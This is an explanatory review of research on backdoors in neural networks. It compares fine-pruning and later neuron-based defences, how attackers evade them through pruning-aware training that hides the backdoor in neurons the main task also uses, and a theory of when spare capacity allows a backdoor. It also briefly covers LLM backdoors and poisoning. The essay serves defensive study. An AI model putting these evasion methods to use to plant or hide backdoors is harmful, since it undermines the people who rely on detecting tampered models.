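In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a backdoored network that classified small colour photographs into ten classes. The trigger was a picture blended into the whole image. Fine-tuning for 100 passes over 5% of the clean training images only lowered the attack success rate from 97.7% to 82.2%. Zhu and colleagues then measured the gradient for each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer on a batch of 256 clean images, and sorted the neurons by trigger-activated change, Zheng and colleagues'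 measure of how much a neuron responds to the trigger.

According to the 2018 account, the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor should have had gradients near zero and the others larger ones. Instead, all the gradients were very small, with no significant difference between the two ends of the ranking. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the network already fitting the clean images, which leaves hardly any error to correct. If so, fine-tuning barely changes the backdoor neurons for the same reason that it barely changes the others, and dormancy has little to do with it. This result comes from one network with one kind of trigger, but it shows that the failure of fine-tuning to remove a backdoor is not in itself evidence that the backdoor sits in silent neurons.

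They also repeated the comparison of defences over ten attacks. Fine-tuning alone lowered the average attack success rate from 95.7% to 38.8%, and fine-pruning lowered it to 21.7%. Results varied widely between attacks. Fine-tuning alone reduced the success rate of a simple BadNets attack from 93.8% to 1.7%, but left that of an attack with a trigger hidden in the image's low frequencies at 93.9%. Fine-pruning did much worse than fine-tuning alone against two attacks, leaving success rates of 78.7% instead of 10.8% and 67.7% instead of 35.5%. These two results are hard to reconcile with a backdoor in dormant neurons, since removing them before fine-tuning should only have helped.

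*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) found that large training steps tend to make a network forget its trigger, while small ones preserve clean accuracy. When a backdoored network was adapted to a new set of images, 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 94.5% to 22.1%. A schedule that alternated between large and small steps reduced it to 9.6% in three passes. A weight with zero gradient does not change at any step size, so the faster forgetting must have come from weights with nonzero gradients on clean images, whether in the backdoor neurons or elsewhere. Liu and colleagues describe fine-tuning as using a smaller step size than the original training, which makes the disappearance of the face backdoor more surprising.

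The share of triggered examples in the training data may also affect whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested four attacks on a ten-class image classifier. Fine-tuning worked against three of them when at least 10% of the training images were poisoned, but failed at 5% or less. At 1%, a BadNets backdoor still worked on 99.8% of triggered images after fine-tuning. Min and colleagues also plotted how one of the networks represented its inputs just before the final layer. At 10% poisoning, the triggered images formed their own cluster, while at 1% they were mixed in with clean images of the target class.

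If backdoors sit in silent neurons, one would expect the reverse, because clean data shouldn't be able to reach a backdoor that is well separated from clean processing. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, since a backdoor can form a separate cluster without occupying a separate set of neurons. But the poisoning rate doesn't explain the 2018 results either. Liu and colleagues reported that the trigger was on the faces of 14% of the people in the face data, on 9% of the speech recordings and on half of the traffic-sign images. Fine-tuning worked on the faces and partly on the speech, as Min and colleagues' threshold would suggest, but it hardly affected the traffic-sign backdoor, which had by far the highest rate. The traffic-sign attack also used random target classes and a more complicated network, and three networks are too few to separate these factors.

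### Limits of the 2018 evidence

A defender without the trigger can't tell when pruning has disabled the backdoor. Clean accuracy stays almost flat over most of the removals. The attack success rate does collapse, but only someone who has the trigger can measure it. A cautious defender who stopped after removing 60% of the layer's neurons would have a network with good clean accuracy and a working backdoor. Continuing until clean accuracy falls solves this only if the backdoor neurons are pruned before the ones the main task needs. Later defences have tried other signs of a backdoor neuron, such as sensitivity to adversarial noise, but *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* reports that more recent methods using only clean data still find a limited share of the neurons that respond most to the trigger.

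The experiments pruned only the last convolutional layer. Gu and colleagues had suggested that larger networks build up their trigger detector over several layers. If so, the earlier part of the detector remained after pruning. An attack success rate of zero therefore doesn't show that a network has lost everything it learned about the trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took networks that later defences had cleaned and briefly retrained them on a small number of triggered images. The backdoors returned quickly, while networks that had never had a backdoor did not learn one in the same time.

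All three networks were convolutional and used ReLU, and Liu and colleagues warned that the defence might not carry over to networks designed for language. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) still describe neuron pruning methods for classifiers as difficult to transfer directly to language models that generate text. Their own method searches for a phrase that acts like the trigger, then weakens the neurons whose activation differs most between prompts with and without the phrase, rather than looking for dormant neurons. Intervening on only 0.1% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate to less than 5% of its original value.

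Even among image classifiers, how well fine-pruning works depends on how the attacker trained the network. Garg, who had also worked on the 2018 experiments, and Veldanda trained a sunglasses backdoor with different settings, and fine-pruning lowered its attack success rate only from 99.98% to 95.97%. In the later comparison, fine-pruning brought the attack success rate below 20% for only one of nine backdoored networks.

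Liu and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could defeat fine-pruning by supplying weights close to a minimum of the error on clean data where the backdoor still works, and they could not guarantee that such weights couldn't be found. Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning would help, since enough noise amounts to training from scratch, but they left open how much would be needed. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) later found that ordinary attacks often leave a network in a similar position. Fine-tuning on all the available clean data struggled to move the weights out of what it calls a "backdoor region", although moving them out did little harm to performance on clean data. Liu and colleagues also tried a more direct way to evade pruning, training the backdoor into the neurons that clean inputs already use.

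## Backdoors that share neurons with the main task

Liu and colleagues trained networks to use the same reduced set of neurons in the last convolutional layer for clean and triggered behaviour. They call these networks pruning-aware. In the face network, about 84% of that layer stayed inactive both on clean faces and on faces with the sunglasses, and the two kinds of input activated the same remaining neurons. About 15% of the layer was active in the speech network (38 of 256 channels) and about 3% in the traffic-sign network. That 3% would be about eight channels if the layer also had 256, like the one Gu and colleagues examined.

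The pruning-aware face network had more dormant neurons than the ordinary backdoored one, but its backdoor used none of them. So a backdoor does not need dormant neurons, even in a layer that has many.

### Did the traffic-sign network run out of room?

Liu and colleagues' figures show a gap in clean accuracy between the ordinary and the pruning-aware networks for traffic signs, although they write that there was none.

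| (%) | Faces | Speech | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary backdoor | 97.8 | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Clean accuracy, pruning-aware | 97.4 | 98.8 | 82.0 |
| Attack success rate, ordinary backdoor | 100.0 | 77.0 | 99.1 |
| Attack success rate, pruning-aware | 99.8 | 78.0 | 89.9 |

The speech gap amounts to three or four recordings, and the traffic-sign gap to about 50 of the 1,724 test images. Random variation in the test images would rarely produce a traffic-sign gap that large, but two training runs of the same network can differ by a few percentage points, and the comparison has only one network of each kind.

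The gap may be a sign of capacity running out. If two behaviours compete for too few neurons, both should get worse. The gap appears in the network with by far the smallest active share, and the backdoor got worse there too. By the formula for the attack success rate, the pruning-aware network classified about 8% of the signs with a Post-it note correctly, compared with under 1% for the ordinary one.

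The fine-tuning results complicate this. Further training on clean signs raised the pruning-aware network's clean accuracy from 82.0% to 87.2%, above the ordinary network's, which rose from 84.9% to 85.7%. This training doesn't update neurons that are silent on clean inputs, so the idle part of the layer probably stayed idle, and the small active part was enough for the main task. The attack success rate fell from 89.9% to 41.9%. Clean accuracy may have risen because the backdoor took up less of the active neurons' capacity, or because half of the images in the attacker's last round of training had wrong labels and fine-tuning used only correct ones.

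Liu and colleagues don't report results for a network confined to the same few neurons and trained without a backdoor, which would separate these explanations. They also don't report how accuracy changed with the size of the active set, which they chose. They restricted only one layer, so the others may have had plenty of spare capacity. The gap is at most weak evidence of a limit, and it suggests that any limit is reached only when the active neurons are a very small fraction of the layer.

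### How one neuron can serve two behaviours

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways a backdoor could share neurons with the main task. A trigger could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. For example, if a network recognises stop signs using a neuron that detects octagons, a sticker that silences this neuron changes the answer without activating anything new. Alternatively, the backdoor could depend on how strongly a neuron fires, since ReLU outputs have no upper limit.

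Suppose a neuron outputs between 0 and 4 on clean images, and the trigger adds 6. A neuron in the next layer computes max(0, a − 5), where a is the first neuron's output. It outputs 0 on every clean image and between 1 and 5 on triggered ones. Both the main task and the backdoor now depend on the first neuron, so removing it damages both. The spare capacity here is a range of activation that clean images never reach, which belongs with unused directions rather than idle units.

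But in this example the next-layer neuron is dormant in the 2018 sense. Liu and colleagues measured activity only in the last convolutional layer, so each network's later layers could contain dormant backdoor neurons even though that layer has none. The pruning-aware result therefore shows that the backdoor can share neurons with the main task in one layer, but not that it does so in every layer.

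### Pruning and fine-tuning the shared neurons

Pruning the least active neurons no longer worked. In the face network, clean accuracy fell first and was already below 23% by the time the attack success rate dropped. In the speech network, lowering the attack success rate to 13% now reduced clean accuracy by 55 points, compared with 4 points in the ordinary backdoored network. In the traffic-sign network, the attack success rate stayed high throughout pruning.

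Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning should work better on backdoors that share neurons with the main task, because clean inputs activate those neurons and so correct their weights. The traffic-sign results support this, as fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 92.1% in the ordinary network and 41.9% in the pruning-aware one. The speech results contradict it, with rates of 43.5% in the ordinary network and 52.0% in the pruning-aware one. Fine-tuning removed the face backdoor from both networks.

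In the speech network, fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to zero, while fine-tuning reduced it only to 52.0%. This is another puzzle, because Liu and colleagues say that pruning a pruning-aware network removes only the silent neurons. If those neurons are silent on every input, removing them changes nothing, and fine-pruning should do about as well as fine-tuning. Perhaps the pruning went further and removed some active neurons, or some of the silent neurons became active once fine-tuning changed the layers below. The paper doesn't establish which.

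### Response to the trigger and effect of removal

Being dormant on clean inputs is therefore a poor way to define a backdoor neuron. Zheng and colleagues' trigger-activated change instead measures a channel's response to the trigger, as the average distance between its activations with and without the trigger. If the trigger raises channel A's activation from 0 to 5 and channel B's from 20 to 25, both score 5, although A is dormant on clean images and B is very active. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (November 2025) uses a signed version, the activation with the trigger minus the activation without it. The sign shows whether the trigger raises or lowers a neuron's activation, but rises and falls on different images can cancel.

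Neither version shows whether the main task needs the channel. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed one channel at a time and measured how much the error rose on clean images and on triggered images, with the triggered error measured against the attacker's label. They call a channel clean if only the clean error rises a lot, backdoor if only the triggered error does, hybrid if both do, and redundant if neither does.

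They applied this to ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, with six different backdoors. Their plots show hybrid channels, even though nobody had trained these networks to make the two behaviours overlap. Earlier defences mostly assumed such channels were rare.

Li and colleagues assume that some weights in a hybrid channel serve the main task and others serve the backdoor. This is plausible, since a channel in the last layers of ResNet-18 has 4,608 incoming weights. But they don't test the assumption weight by weight, and in the example above one neuron served both behaviours with the same weights.

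### Finding backdoor neurons without the trigger

A defender doesn't have the trigger, so researchers have looked for signs of backdoor neurons in the network itself or in its response to clean data. Several of these signs work well in the papers that introduced them, but they differ in whether they could be used to find a neuron that is completely silent on clean inputs.

**Sensitivity to perturbation.** In 2021 Wu and Wang, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by factors slightly above or below 1, choosing the factors that did most harm on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same limit, and most of the errors were in favour of the attacker's target class, although no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang then gave every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights,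 and looked for the masks that minimise

α · L(m) + (1 − α) · max L(m, perturbed),

where L is the error on clean images and the maximum is over all perturbations within the limit. With α at 0.2, most of the emphasis is on staying accurate when perturbed. Neurons whose masks end up near zero are removed from the network.

ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons by their count, and removing about 5% of them was enough. For a backdoor whose trigger is a picture blended into the whole image, removing 233 neurons lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0.46% and clean accuracy from 94.8% to 93.4%. The results varied greatly by layer. In a small digit classifier, removing two neurons from the second layer lowered the attack success rate to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer of the same network left the attack success rate at 4.42% and lowered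 clean accuracy to 92.48%. So the same backdoor can be much easier to separate from the main task in one layer than in another.

Wu and Wang explain the sensitivity by assuming that backdoor neurons output almost nothing on clean images until a perturbation activates them. That can't be right for neurons far below their threshold. The neuron from the previous section outputs a = max(0, 2t + 0.1x − 1), where t is 0 without the trigger and x lies between 0 and 1. Wu and Wang allow changes of up to 40% in the weights and bias. The change that raises the output most turns the expression inside the max into 0.14x − 0.6 on clean images, which is always negative, so the neuron still outputs 0. If the bias were −0.05 instead of −1, the same change would give 0.14x − 0.03, and the largest clean output would rise from 0.05 to 0.11. The marker can pick out this second neuron, which is already slightly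 active on clean images. It would find the first only if perturbations in earlier layers produced a false trigger signal.

**Channel Lipschitz constants.** A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the image that caused it. A channel that turns a small sticker into a large activation must have a high one. Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound that needs no data:

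bound for channel k in layer l = ‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁),

where wₖ stands for the channel's own weights and each σ is the most that an earlier layer can stretch its input. The earlier layers contribute the same product to every channel in a layer, so it is enough to compare the channels' own weights. Zheng and colleagues remove those more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. If the average is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.2, every channel above 1.6 goes.

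The bound correlated strongly with trigger-activated change in a network with a *BadNets* backdoor. Across seven attacks on a classifier of small photographs, removing the outlying channels lowered the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81% and clean accuracy from 94.03% to 93.36%. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the attack success rate fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and clean accuracy fell by about one point.

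This marker could find both silent and active neurons because it doesn't depend on activations. Its success shows that these backdoors used channels with unusually large weights, and that the network could perform most of the main task without those channels. It is not evidence that the channels were dormant.

A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum of its inputs before ReLU sets negative values to zero. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, 2022) found that clean and triggered images produce nearly the same bell curve of pre-activations in an ordinary neuron, but two separate curves in a typical backdoor neuron.

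The difference between a neuron's clean and triggered values can leave a detectable trace. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each neuron's values using a mean and variance recorded during training. If a neuron's clean values have mean 0 and variance 1, its triggered values have mean 5 and variance 1, and a tenth of the training images had the trigger, the recorded mean is 0.5 and the recorded variance is 3.25. A defender who runs clean images through the network measures a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the mismatch identifies the neuron as suspect. Averaged over seven attacks on small photographs, removing the mismatched neurons lowered the attack success rate from 98.3% to 3.2% and clean accuracy from 94.3% to 93.9%. Ten clean images were enough for three of the attacks.

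The clean curve doesn't have to lie below zero. In the backdoor neuron that Zheng and colleagues plot, the values run from 0 to about 1, so the neuron seems to have been active on clean images too, only differently. They also report that removing backdoor neurons raised clean accuracy in one network from 93.86% to 93.88%, and suggest that such neurons may harm the main task. The rise amounts to two images in a test set of 10,000, which is too few to support the suggestion.

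**Weight changes under unlearning.** In 2024 Lin, Liu and colleagues proposed training a copy of the network to get clean images wrong, which they call unlearning, and comparing its weights with the original's. They take the neurons whose weights changed most to be the backdoor neurons. This conflicts with the 2018 picture of backdoor neurons as silent on clean images. A neuron that is exactly silent on clean images gets zero gradient from them, whether the training is meant to improve the network's answers or spoil them. Its weights would not change and it would rank last, unless unlearning first changed the layers below. The method can therefore only work for backdoor neurons that clean images activate at least a little.

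### How well the markers agree

*Robust Backdoor Removal* retested several of these defences on the same networks, with six attacks on each of its image sets. The figures below are averages over the six attacks. Fine-pruning and the unlearning defence also fine-tune the network after removing neurons.

| Neurons removed | Ten kinds of photograph: attack success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | 43 kinds of traffic sign: attack success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
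|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 93.7 | 99.0 | 94.2 |
| Least active on clean inputs (fine-pruning) | 19.6 | 93.5 | 65.4 | 94.8 |
| Most sensitive to perturbation | 49.3 | 89.9 | 59.4 | 84.2 |
| Highest Lipschitz bound | 29.3 | 75.7 | 52.0 | 80.8 |
| Largest change under unlearning | 47.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 93.2 |

No marker did nearly as well as in its original paper, and the oldest did best on the photographs. A related unlearning method did far better on the traffic signs, leaving 14.5%, but worse than all of these on the photographs, leaving 62.7%. Some of the failures may come from the defences' settings, which are hard to transfer between networks. In the 2025 tests, ordinary fine-tuning also replaced the last step of the 2024 unlearning defence, because the original step lowered accuracy too much.

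One striking case is not visible in the Lipschitz average. In a network backdoored with a slight warping of the image as the trigger, removing the channels with the largest weights lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 10.2% and left the attack success rate at 100%. With ten classes, these figures mean that the network assigned almost every image to the attacker's class. Zheng and colleagues had defended the same design against the same attack with a loss of 0.4 points in clean accuracy. In the later network, the main task evidently depended on the removed channels.

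*Robust Backdoor Removal* also compared each marker's choices with the neurons that really had the highest trigger-activated change. The overlap was often low or varied from one image set to another. The paper therefore tries to reconstruct the change itself, in the layer just before the final scores. For each class c, it finds the shortest shift s that would move every clean image into that class:

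minimise ½‖s‖² such that (w_c − w_j) · (x̂ + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image and every other class j.

Here x̂ is the image's list of activations in that layer, and w_c and w_j are the weights with which the final layer computes the scores for classes c and j. If there is only one other class, the image furthest behind trails by 6 points and the two lists of weights differ by a vector of length 3, then the shortest shift has length 2. A backdoor's target class should need an unusually short shift, because training has already made a small change enough to produce that class. In the backdoored photograph classifiers, the target class's shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than average, while the next shortest was at most 0.55 standard deviations shorter than average. The target class's shift also closely resembled the change in activations that the trigger actually caused.

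Locating a fixed shift means finding a direction in the layer's activations, and many neurons can contribute to that direction. Removing the neurons that contribute most was a poor way to remove the shift. After the defender removed a fifth of the layer, starting with the largest contributors, the photograph classifiers still followed the backdoor on 46.0% of triggered images, and average clean accuracy had fallen from 93.7% to 90.7%.

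In one traffic-sign classifier, the same pruning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.3%, but fine-tuning on clean images then raised it to 98.8%. The fine-tuning used no triggered images, so the remaining neurons must still have carried enough of the trigger signal for ordinary training to reconnect it to the target class. Training the photograph classifiers to answer correctly even with the shift added worked much better. It left an attack success rate of 2.4% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

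The method requires a single target class. A backdoor that turns each digit into the next one up can't work by a fixed shift, for the reason given earlier about the ten digit scores. The paper leaves backdoors with several target classes to future work.

### Concentrated and spread-out backdoors

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, used the real triggers to find the neurons with the highest trigger-activated change in networks with ten ordinary backdoors, then removed those neurons. For every backdoor, at least one cut-off removed it and kept clean accuracy high. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 46.0% above, because that test removed a fixed fifth of the neurons based on an estimate, whereas Xu and colleagues measured the change exactly and could try every cut-off.

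Xu and colleagues also noticed that less visible triggers can be easier to remove. After four pruning defences, the average attack success rate was 33.9% for a visible patch and 39.7% for a blended picture, but only 2.6% for a slight warping and 0.8% for a trigger that varies from image to image. They conjecture that a trigger that changes the image only slightly needs a stronger response inside the network. If so, the backdoor's concentration results partly from the choice of trigger rather than from where the network had spare capacity.

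Researchers have shown that a backdoor can be spread so widely through a network that removing the neurons most sensitive to the trigger also harms clean accuracy. Such a network has no group of neurons that is necessary for the backdoor but not for the main task.

*Quarantine* (2022), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, pruned the weights of backdoored networks and found some sparse subnetworks that still followed the backdoor but classified clean images no better than chance. A backdoor evidently needs far fewer weights than the main task, but the main task may use those weights too. If the main task depends on 100 weights and the backdoor on five of them, removing the other 95 destroys the main task and leaves the backdoor intact. To show that the five were spare, one would have to remove them and find the main task unharmed.

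### Which backdoors were dormant?

The strongest evidence for backdoors that are both localised and dormant comes from cases where fine-tuning fails on its own but works after the least active neurons are pruned. The ordinary traffic-sign network of 2018 is one such case, and the speech network is a less clear one. In Zheng and colleagues' later tests on 200 classes, with a trigger that varied from image to image, the attack success rate was 89.9% after fine-tuning alone and 0.2% after fine-pruning. Even here, "dormant" probably means nearly inactive, since Gu and colleagues' scaling experiment showed some activity on clean images in such neurons.

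Other backdoors are localised but active. Attackers build pruning-aware networks to have this property, but it also arose without being designed in the blended-picture backdoor tested by Xu and colleagues. Fine-pruning left that backdoor's attack success rate at 99.99%. Removing the neurons most sensitive to perturbation lowered the rate to 0.33%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 93.6%. The backdoor was in active neurons that the main task could do without.

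Spread-out backdoors have so far come from training designed to produce them, but the hybrid channels suggest that ordinary backdoors often share some neurons with the main task.

The evidence is against assigning each kind of attack to just one of these groups. *Robust Backdoor Removal* tested the blended-picture attack on the same network design and photographs as Xu and colleagues, but with twice the share of poisoned images and half as many passes over the data. Fine-pruning lowered the attack success rate to 14.0%, while removing the neurons most sensitive to perturbation left it at 91.1%, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found. The defences' settings also differed, so the backdoor's location may not entirely explain the reversal. Still, silence on clean inputs seems unlikely to be a fixed property of a backdoor if the same attack gives opposite results in two training runs.

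## A theory of excess capacity: when a second behaviour fits for free

A backdoor's location can change from one training run to the next, so it is a poor guide to whether the network had room for the backdoor. Manoj and Blum studied this question without looking at neurons, by asking whether any classifier the learner could have chosen gives the right answer on every ordinary input and the attacker's answer on triggered ones.

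### The learner, the data and the patch

The learner picks a classifier from a fixed class H, such as all linear classifiers that take three numbers as input. Ordinary inputs come from a distribution D, which may cover only part of the domain of possible inputs. A true labeller h* gives the correct label, +1 or −1, for every possible input, including those that D never produces. Manoj and Blum assume that h* belongs to H, so H always contains a perfect classifier. The learner chooses a member of H that makes the fewest errors on the training set, a rule called empirical risk minimisation.

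A patch is a function that turns one input into another, for example by adding a sticker to a stop sign in a photograph. Manoj and Blum allow only patches that leave the true label of ordinary inputs unchanged, as the sticker does. The attacker knows D and h*, and chooses a patch and a target label. The attacker then takes random examples of the other label, patches them, relabels them as the target and adds them to the training set. The attack succeeds if some classifier in H fits the clean and poisoned examples without error, and the learner very probably ends up with a classifier that is accurate on clean data and gives the target label to nearly all patched inputs.

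### A trigger in the third dimension

Suppose that every clean input is a list of three numbers, either (1, x₂, 0) or (−1, x₂, 0), with x₂ anywhere between −1 and 1. The true label is the sign of the first number. The learner uses linear classifiers, which compute the score

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

and answer with its sign. The weights (1, 0, 0) are right on every input. The trigger adds (0, 0, 2), which doesn't affect the true label.

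If the weights change to (1, 0, w₃), a clean input scores x₁ + w₃·0 = x₁ for any w₃. A triggered negative input (−1, x₂, 2) scores −1 + 2w₃, which is positive when w₃ exceeds 0.5. At w₃ = 0.6 it scores 0.2, so the classifier answers +1 to every triggered input and still gets every clean input right. The clean scores are identical to the original classifier's, so a test that measured confidence as well as accuracy would find no difference on clean inputs.

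This works because the clean data never use the third dimension. If they did, the same change would reduce accuracy. Suppose the clean inputs are spread evenly over a cube in which all three numbers run from −1 to 1, and the label is still the sign of the first. The weights (1, 0, w₃) now misclassify an input whenever w₃x₃ has the opposite sign to x₁ and a larger magnitude. For w₃ between 0 and 1, this happens on a share w₃/4 of clean inputs, or 15% at w₃ = 0.6. Only w₃ = 0 gives no errors, and then the trigger has no effect on the score.

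### Counting the free choices

Manoj and Blum turn this into a number called memorization capacity. It is the largest number k of separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k to which the learner's class can give arbitrary labels while staying right on the distribution. In symbols, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k from {+1, −1}, there must be a classifier ĥ in H such that

- ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and
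- Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1 for x drawn from D.

These sets must lie off the distribution, because mislabelling a set with positive probability under D would cause errors on clean data and break the second condition. In the example, the triggered negative inputs form such a set, because w₃ = 0.6 labels them all +1 and w₃ = 0 labels them all −1. The capacity is therefore at least 1.

The total flexibility of the class sets an upper limit. The usual measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, as in the example, the VC dimension equals the number of input dimensions. With three dimensions, the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) can get any of the eight combinations of labels, because each weight sets the label of one point,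 but no four points can get all sixteen.

Memorization capacity can never exceed the VC dimension. If we choose one point from each of the k sets, the class can label these k points in every way, so its VC dimension is at least k. Capacity equals the VC dimension if the main task is trivial. For example, if every clean input is all zeros, a linear classifier through the origin in d dimensions is correct whatever its weights, so all d weights are free for other uses. At the other extreme, the class in the cube example has VC dimension 3 but a capacity of zero. Spare capacity in this sense therefore depends on the data as well as on the size of the model.

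### Two theorems

If the patches available to the attacker can produce at least one set that the learner's class can memorise, a successful poisoning attack exists. The number of poisoned examples it needs is proportional to

(VC(H) + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack goes wrong. With a VC dimension of 3 and both tolerances at 5%, this comes to 120 times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The size of the clean training set doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number is enough for a thousand clean examples or a billion. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, point to a similar finding in large language models, where the number of malicious documents needed for a backdoor barely grew with the amount of training text.

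In the proof, memorisation guarantees that some classifier fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, so a learner that minimises training error will make no errors on either. With enough examples of each kind, a classifier that makes no errors on them will very probably be right on almost all new inputs of each kind too. The same argument shows that a capacity of at least k allows k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

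The second theorem is the converse, that no attack can succeed when the capacity is zero. The proof has two cases, depending on whether the set of patched inputs that the attacker wants to move to the target label has positive probability under D. If it does, some clean inputs look just like triggered ones, and the backdoor misclassifies them. If a tenth of clean inputs were like this and the backdoor worked on all of them, clean accuracy would fall by ten points. If the set has probability zero, h* gives it one label and the backdoored classifier gives it the other, while both are right on clean data. The set is then memorisable, so the capacity is at least 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is zero.

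### Three kinds of data

Manoj and Blum calculate the capacity for several learning problems. If a linear classifier takes inputs in d dimensions and its clean data lie in a subspace of s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. In the worked example this is 3 − 2 = 1. For a linear classifier of 28-by-28-pixel digit images, d is 784. If 80 of those pixels were dark in every clean image, the capacity would be at least 80, one for each dark pixel. Gu and colleagues put their trigger in such pixels, in a corner that no clean digit reaches.

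The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to any given low-dimensional subspace. If the data occupy 100 of 10,000 dimensions, typically only about a tenth of a random trigger's length lies within their subspace. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger works with high probability once d is large enough compared with s and with the gap between the classes.

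The cube is a simple case of their second example, linear classifiers whose data fill a convex body (a solid shape without dents or holes). Any tilt of the boundary misclassifies a slice of the body, and every slice contains clean data, so the capacity is zero.

Data that fill the whole domain don't always rule out a backdoor, though. In the third example, each input is a number between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and a classifier may switch between +1 and −1 a limited number of times as the input increases. Suppose the true labeller switches s times and the learner's class allows d switches. To mislabel a single point, the classifier needs two more switches, one just before the point and one just after. The capacity is therefore at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. With d = 10 and s = 4, the learner can mislabel three points of its choice. Single points have probability zero, so clean accuracy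 stays perfect. The spare capacity here comes from the extra switches the class allows rather than from unused dimensions of the data. It is also harder to use, because the patch would have to move every input exactly onto one of those points.

### The price in weight norm

Many learning algorithms require not just the right sign but a score of at least 1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones. Among the weights that achieve this, they favour those with the smallest norm, √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²). An input's distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by this norm, so a smaller norm leaves more room for error.

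In the worked example, the clean task needs only the weights (1, 0, 0), with a norm of 1. The backdoor adds the requirement −1 + 2w₃ ≥ 1, so w₃ must be at least 1. The solution with the smallest norm is now (1, 0, 1), with a norm of √2, about 1.41. Clean accuracy is still perfect, but the clean inputs are now 0.71 from the boundary instead of 1. For example, shifting (1, x₂, 0) to (0.5, x₂, −0.5) lowers its score to 0 under the new weights but only to 0.5 under the old ones.

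The price depends on the length L of the trigger, because the requirement becomes −1 + L·w₃ ≥ 1, or w₃ ≥ 2/L.

| Trigger length | Weight on the third number | Norm of the weights | Distance of clean inputs from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.45 |

Manoj and Blum prove a general version. Let γ be the largest distance that a linear classifier can keep between its boundary and all clean data. A weight norm of 1/γ is then enough for the clean task. If training allows no larger norm, and the patch's length is at most γ, no permitted weights give the required scores on enough clean and poisoned examples. Some training error therefore remains, which is a sign that something is wrong with the training set.

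Weights that fit both kinds of example must give some negative input a score of at most −1 and its patched version a score of at least 1. The patch must therefore raise the score by at least 2. It can raise the score by at most its length times the norm of the weights, so the norm must be at least 2 divided by the patch length. If the norm is at most 1/γ, the patch must be at least 2γ long.

In the worked example γ is 1 and the trigger's length is 2, so the theorem's condition on patch size doesn't hold. A learner limited to a norm of exactly 1 still could not fit this backdoor, which needs a norm of 1.41. But a learner allowed a norm of 1.5 could fit it, and in practice nobody knows γ in advance.

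*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* by Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) concludes that if clean data lie in a subspace, a trigger of arbitrarily small size can succeed. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the two are compatible because a very small trigger needs a very large weight. In the example, a trigger of length 0.01 would need a weight of 200, which a learner could choose if its norm were unlimited but not if the limit were tight.

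### What a learner with a limited norm does

Most training procedures add a penalty on the norm and trade it against errors, rather than setting a hard limit. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) worked out what a linear classifier trained this way learns from poisoned data when the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. Each poisoned example is a clean input with a trigger added and the wrong label, so it pulls the weights away from the clean signal. A stronger trigger in training weakens this pull and raises clean accuracy.

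However, if the trigger used later has a fixed strength, an attacker can't simply make the training trigger as strong as possible. Flynn and colleagues found that attack success rises with training strength to a peak and then declines. This may be because a stronger training trigger needs a smaller weight. In the table above, a training trigger of length 20 needs a weight of only 0.1. With that weight, a later trigger of length 2 gives a negative input a score of −0.8, so the input is still classified as negative.

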